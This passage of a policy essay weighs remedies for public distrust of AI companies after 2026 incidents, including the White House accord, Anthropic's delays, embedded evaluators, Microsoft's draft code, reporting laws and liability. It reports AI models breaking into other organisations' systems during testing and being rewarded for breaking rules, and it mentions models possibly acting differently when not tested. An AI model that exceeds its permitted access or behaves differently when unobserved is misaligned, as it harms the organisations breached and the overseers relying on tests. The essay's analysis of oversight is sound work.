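|---|---|---|
| Trust often follows use | The demand for evidence before deployment | No. Some evidence comes only from use |
| Delay withholds benefits | The demand for evidence before deployment | No. Gathering evidence takes time |
| People adopt products from companies they distrust | The claim that acceptance needs evidence of trustworthiness | Partly. Outside protection can replace some of the evidence |
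| A trust requirement rewards publicity | The step from evidence to public trust | Yes, if someone independent judges the evidence |
| Distrust may be right | The assumption that low trust is the problem | Yes. An untrustworthy company fails the test |

The change makes the argument much stronger, but someone must now decide what counts as evidence. If the company or its customer decides, the public has little reason to accept the result. An independent audit before launch could provide some of the evidence, but it could not show how a system behaves after months of real use.

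The new conclusion also leaves out the public's consent. If a panel of experts correctly found a company trustworthy, residents could accept that finding and still object to paying for its power lines. The people affected therefore need some say over the terms, as well as evidence about the company. They don't need a veto in every case, since a small group could then block a service that many others depend on.

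The amount of evidence required before a deployment should depend on how many people it affects and how easily it can be undone. A pilot with a few hundred volunteers needs less evidence than a national service, and it can produce evidence that the national service needs.

### AI agents in a benefits service

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government agency decides 100,000 benefit claims a month and its staff wrongly refuse 2% of them. A company offers AI agents that would collect documents, check whether claimants are eligible and recommend a decision. The agency could introduce the agents in stages and publish in advance the conditions under which it would stop.

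| Stage | Number of claims | What the agents may do |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of old claims | 2,000 | Nothing that affects a claimant |
| Volunteers | 1,000 | Recommend decisions, which staff make |
| Random sample | 5,000 a month | Approve claims; staff decide every possible refusal |
| A quarter of claims | 25,000 a month | The same |
| Full service | 100,000 a month | The same, with random checks by staff |

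The rollout would stop mainly if the agents recommended clearly more wrongful refusals than staff normally make. Independent reviewers would check this at each stage by reviewing a random selection of decisions. If the agents' error rate was 6%, an immediate launch without staff checks would cause 4,000 more wrongful refusals every month. Among 1,000 volunteers, the same error rate would produce about 60 wrong recommendations instead of 20. Chance would almost never produce a difference that large, and staff could correct the mistakes before anyone lost money.

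Reviewers can detect only large faults in a small stage. With an error rate of about 2%, the margin of error is roughly 0.9 percentage points for 1,000 claims, 0.4 for 5,000 and 0.2 for 25,000, if the reviewers check all of them. An increase from 2% to 2.5% could easily go unnoticed among the volunteers but should be clear by the time the agents handle a quarter of claims. At full scale, that increase would mean 500 more errors a month. Each stage therefore has to be large enough for reviewers to detect the faults that would matter at the next one.

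Some events should stop the rollout immediately, whatever the error rate. After the break-ins of 2026, an obvious example is an agent opening records or entering systems without permission. Another is the company trying to conceal an incident. A new version of the model should also go back to an earlier stage, because results from the old version may not apply to it.

The agency must realistically be able to stop using the agents. If it dismisses most of its staff as soon as the agents seem to work, too few people will be left to take over when the agents fail. The agency should therefore keep enough trained staff to handle the claims until the full service has run well for some time, even though this delays much of the saving.

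An independent board that included claimants' representatives could hold the power to stop the deployment, like the local board that Slovic's respondents valued highly. The agency should not hold that power, because it would be tempted to relax the conditions once it had spent money on the system. Claimants could also help set the conditions, since they might care more than officials about how long a wrongly refused person waits for the money.

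The people in the early stages still bear more risk than those who come later. Volunteers have agreed to this, but they are probably more comfortable with technology than other claimants, and their claims may be simpler. Good results among them could therefore be misleading, so the next stage uses a random sample. People in that sample should be able to ask for a human to handle their claim without losing their place in the queue. The agents also should not be able to cut support that someone already receives, as the algorithm did to Tammy Dobbs in Arkansas.

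A staged rollout cannot rule out every failure. Good behaviour in a small trial does not guarantee good behaviour later, as Kokotajlo's point about evaluation scores suggests. Some harm also takes months to appear. A wrongly refused claimant may appeal long afterwards or give up, so each stage should last long enough for appeals to finish, and reviewers should check refusals that nobody appealed.

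Deploying in stages from the start is probably much better than adding stages after a scandal. NHS England planned its four regional tests only after patients and doctors had turned against care.data, and any mistake in those regions would have confirmed their suspicions. If a benefits agency began with volunteers, its first mistakes would affect people who had agreed to take part.

Staged deployment suits software better than data centres. A company can build a data centre in phases, but it cannot test one on 5% of a town's residents, and it is unlikely to demolish the first building if electricity bills rise. Most of the evidence and agreement on terms therefore has to come before construction. Residents and the company could agree in advance on who pays for new power lines and how much water the site may use, and the company could accept penalties for breaking those terms.

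## Do the remedies offered so far meet the test?

Most Britons want the law to deal with AI break-ins, and few would leave the matter to the companies. In August 2026, YouGov asked who bears the most responsibility when an AI system gets into another organisation's computers during testing. More than half (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the system, 14% the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government or regulators, and 7% the organisation that the AI broke into.

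YouGov also asked what rules should prevent such incidents. The most popular was making companies legally liable for damage their AI systems cause (64%), followed by stricter regulation of testing (61%) and independent audits before deployment (42%). Just 24% favoured self-regulation and voluntary codes.

Support for a regulator may be wider still. TechRound reports that in a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, 89% of respondents supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. But 84% feared that the British government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest. At least 73% must hold both views, so most respondents want a regulator but doubt the government that would have to create it.

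### Why a popular measure may not raise trust

People can support a rule because they distrust AI companies, and still distrust them after it takes effect. Someone who wants OpenAI to be liable for damage presumably expects it to cause some. If a court then makes OpenAI pay, this person may feel safer because of the court but trust OpenAI no more than before.

Nakayachi and Watabe found that monitoring and penalties raised trust only when organisations volunteered for them, yet the measures Britons like most are compulsory. That preference is reasonable, because most people probably care more about being safe than about finding out which companies are good.

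YouGov's respondents did not have to weigh trade-offs, because they could support several rules at once and the published questions mention no drawbacks, such as higher prices or slower releases. People may also never hear that a measure they supported has come into force.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of control:

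1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

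In principle, this fits the year's failures quite well. OpenAI's staff saw an alert in June but let the test continue, and a team with the power to insist on a fix might have stopped it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the breach. Directors could have acted on those concerns if someone had been obliged to pass them on.

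The accord is much weaker on how much it demands of companies. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies already did some of these things or had promised to. All six signed, at a meeting with the president, so a signature does not help anyone tell a careful company from a careless one. None of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds.

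Nobody announced a way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". He defended it by praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and arguing that the models are too complex for outsiders to get into easily. If they are that complex, the independent auditors will struggle too. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

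Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the accord more modestly, telling reporters that "this is a start". In Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, he also stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. The accord says that turning its steps into law may make sense over time. But Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thought that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

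Trump also said the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. But the companies agreed only to meet regularly and set standards. American nuclear operators inspect and grade one another's plants, under a regulator's oversight.

Trump spoke of appointing a board of about ten people to watch over the companies. The board would need to be visibly independent, and there is already some reason to doubt that it would be. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations that MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with the president, received in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord, gave $25 million with his wife.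 The donations do not prove that anyone bought lenient treatment, but sceptics would certainly cite them.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic announced more demanding steps on November 30. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and improve its alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable.

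Dario Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a research group, suggest that the delay has a much smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic loses far less than six weeks of progress because its other research continues in the meantime.

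Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait, provided that Anthropic keeps it up for as long as AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. All these figures are the middle of a very wide range.

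Lifland's figures measure how much later dangerous AI would arrive, but Amodei's stated aim was to make the next model safer. If Anthropic's engineers make the weights much harder to steal in those six weeks, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous AI arrives no later. The public gains little if they achieve little, however much money the company loses, so any assessment of the delay should check what Anthropic did with the time.

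Outsiders cannot yet check Anthropic's declared pause in pretraining. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one person asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic could have just finished one round of pretraining and need its computers for the next stage anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would expose it. The possibility of whistleblowing offers some protection, but employees across the industry may be more hesitant to speak out since OpenAI's disputed dismissals.

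A delay, even an expensive one, is also an imperfect signal of good character, because six weeks without pretraining costs careful and careless companies roughly the same.

### Outside evaluators

Letting in outside evaluators is a better signal than a delay because a careless company has much more to fear than a careful one from what they might find. It also puts little burden on a careful company, much less than a delay would.

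*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have roughly the same access as its employees. Amodei explained why in a September essay. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, he wrote, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He now wants the law to require every leading developer to have such evaluators, who would judge whether its safety practices are adequate and whether staff follow them.

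Evaluators working inside the company are a better remedy for the failures of 2026 than the pre-deployment audits that 42% of Britons supported. The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test, so an auditor who arrived shortly before a launch would have been too late. An evaluator working alongside the staff in June could have asked why they were letting the test continue.

But outside evaluators can make mistakes too, as Irregular did when it left Gemini with internet access. They also depend on the company for information and possibly for their fees, and staff may be slower to share information since the OpenAI dismissals.

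To reassure the public, the evaluators would need the right to publish their conclusions without the company's permission, and a contract that the company cannot end because it dislikes a report. Amodei hopes to "formalize" Anthropic's voluntary steps over time, but the company can withdraw them until he does.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

Voluntary steps would matter less if Congress passed a strong law, and Anthropic has been trying to influence its contents. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough."

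Six weeks later, Amodei's essay set out principles for legislation that were closer to what the critics wanted. The table compares the two, using passages of the essay quoted by Lifland and in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

| Question | Leaked bill, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who may test the models? | Evaluators, without a licence | Government agencies, or evaluators that they license |
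| When may the government block a model? | After showing a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | When the risk to the public is unacceptable, through a defined administrative process |
| What happens to state laws? | The federal law overrides some of them | States may go further in most areas |

Anthropic may have listened to its critics, or it may ask for less in private than in public. The next version of the bill should help show which. This is an unusually easy test of the company's integrity, as long as the public gets to see the text, which last time happened only because of a leak.

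Amodei also wants companies to disclose serious incidents publicly, and he argues that complying with a new AI law should not protect them from lawsuits. Lifland supports mandatory testing and embedded evaluators but thinks the plan as a whole is too weak. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China, because he expects making superintelligence safe to take many years.

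Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind the essay. Amodei believes a leading company can start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices. He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but thinks Anthropic's effort to stay ahead also pushes competitors to go faster, and that Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate".

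### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has tried to set rules for the models themselves. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a draft, published in September, that puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and completing a task. Under the draft, a model must let people shut it down and must fail a task rather than get around a rule to finish it.

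That last rule addresses one cause of the Hugging Face breach, which was that training had sometimes rewarded OpenAI's models for breaking rules. But a written rule has no effect until a company trains its models to follow it, and Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Microsoft says a revised version will guide its development from 2027.

The code also does nothing about staff who ignore an alert. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, came closer to addressing that problem in October, when he argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. He said in The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026) that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. But OpenAI's staff could have stopped their test in June and decided not to.

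One advantage of a published code is that once Microsoft releases a model trained on it, anyone can give the model a task it cannot complete within the rules and see what it does. But the model might behave differently when it has more freedom than a test allows.

### Incident reports and lawsuits

Some developers must already report incidents by law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives them 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to tell the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European Union's AI Act requires the developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay.

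California's duty to report incidents may not prevent another silence like Google's, because it defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts only if the model uses it to escape its developer's controls, this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. As far as anyone knows, neither the Hugging Face breach nor Gemini's break-ins injured anyone, so the law may not have required a report on either.

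The reports are also confidential, and California will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and security details and may make companies more open, but the public will not learn which company had the incident. Amodei's proposal for public disclosure would do more for trust if the definition of a serious incident included break-ins that hurt nobody.

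Lawsuits can reveal more. Duball reports that a legal advocacy group and a law firm have filed a class action against OpenAI over the breach, under a California computer fraud law. They argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying its models acted on their own. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws apply to harm caused by chatbots.

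Liability was the most popular measure in YouGov's poll, and there is a good argument for it, since a careless company currently pays only part of the cost of its failures and damages would make it pay more. But a court can compensate only for harm that someone can prove. Hugging Face could calculate the cost of cleaning up its servers, but a developer that lost customers because of a competitor's failure would find it very hard to recover the money. Cases also take years, and companies often settle them before a court makes any evidence public.

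### The Manchester Compact

On the day Anthropic announced its delay, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*).

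Burnham justified the urgency by warning that AI might soon reach a tipping point and improve itself without human direction. An international agreement could also cover work that a British law would struggle to reach, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all based in the United States. Lifland also argues for international agreement, because the United States cannot slow down for long by itself without losing its lead over China.

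Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. So the large majority who want a regulator with enforcement powers may have to wait for twenty governments with very different views of AI to agree. One is led by Trump, who promised on the day of the accord to "never stifle" AI's growth.

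### The measures compared

The table compares each measure with the four criteria drawn earlier from the research on trust repair. Its entry for Anthropic's bill is based on the description in Amodei's November essay, since the company is rewriting the leaked version.

| Measure | Fit to the cause | Cost to the company | Can outsiders check it? | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Good, for break-ins and ignored warnings | Low; it overlaps with existing practice | Hardly; auditors report to the board | Weak; there is no penalty for leaving |
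| Anthropic's training delay and release pause | Depends on how the company uses the time | Probably high | Not yet | Temporary |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Poor for the failures of 2026; meant for more capable AI | Moderate | Only with evaluators inside | An experiment |
| Evaluators inside the company | Good | Low for a careful company, high for a careless one | Yes, if they may publish | Weak without a contract or law |
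| Amodei's proposals for legislation | Good | High | Yes | Strong, if Congress passes them |
| Microsoft's draft code | Good for models, poor for staff | None so far | Yes, by testing released models | Unknown |
| Reporting duties | Poor for break-ins without injuries | Low | Regulators can; the public cannot | Strong |
| Legal liability | Good, where victims can prove harm | Potentially very high | Partly, through court documents | Strong |
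| Manchester Compact | Good in outline | None so far | Unknown | Unknown |

None of the measures now in operation does well on all four parts of the test. The laws last, but they miss many of the failures or take years to work. The voluntary steps address the failures better but depend on the company's continued goodwill. Evaluators inside the company come closest to meeting the test. Anthropic could supply most of what is missing, without waiting for Congress, by signing a contract that it cannot cancel and that lets the evaluators publish.

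### Has any of this changed trust?

No survey has measured trust in AI companies before and after any of these measures. A Reuters/Ipsos poll on September 17–20, reported in The Straits Times, could serve as a baseline for measuring the accord's effect. In that poll, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. If the pollsters asked 1,000 people the same question before and after the accord, they could detect a change of about four points. They could not attribute that change to the accord alone, because the OpenAI dismissals and the lawsuit by eight states followed within about two weeks of the signing.

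The October polls by Navigator Research and ABC News are of little help because they covered AI in general rather than trust in the companies. The "trust collapse" that Pandey described six weeks after the signing suggests at most that the accord had not ended the distrust. Anthropic's steps and the Manchester Compact are too recent for any poll to have measured their effect.

The closest thing to a test comes from British social care, where the charity Nesta ran workshops on Magic Notes, an AI tool that writes up social workers' conversations. According to TechRound, 13% of participants were satisfied with the existing process before the workshops, and 74% thought afterwards that the tool's benefits outweighed its risks. The 61-point gap does not measure a gain in trust, because the two figures come from different questions. Participants could have been unhappy with the existing process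 and already in favour of the tool before the workshops began.

The workshops did let people try the tool and learn how staff check its work, which is more than any AI company has offered the public after a break-in. Researchers could test a remedy like Anthropic's in a similar way by telling a random half of their respondents what the company's evaluators may see and publish, telling the other half nothing, and asking everyone how much they trust Anthropic. They could add a group who read that the law had forced the company to admit the evaluators, to find out whether volunteering affects trust.
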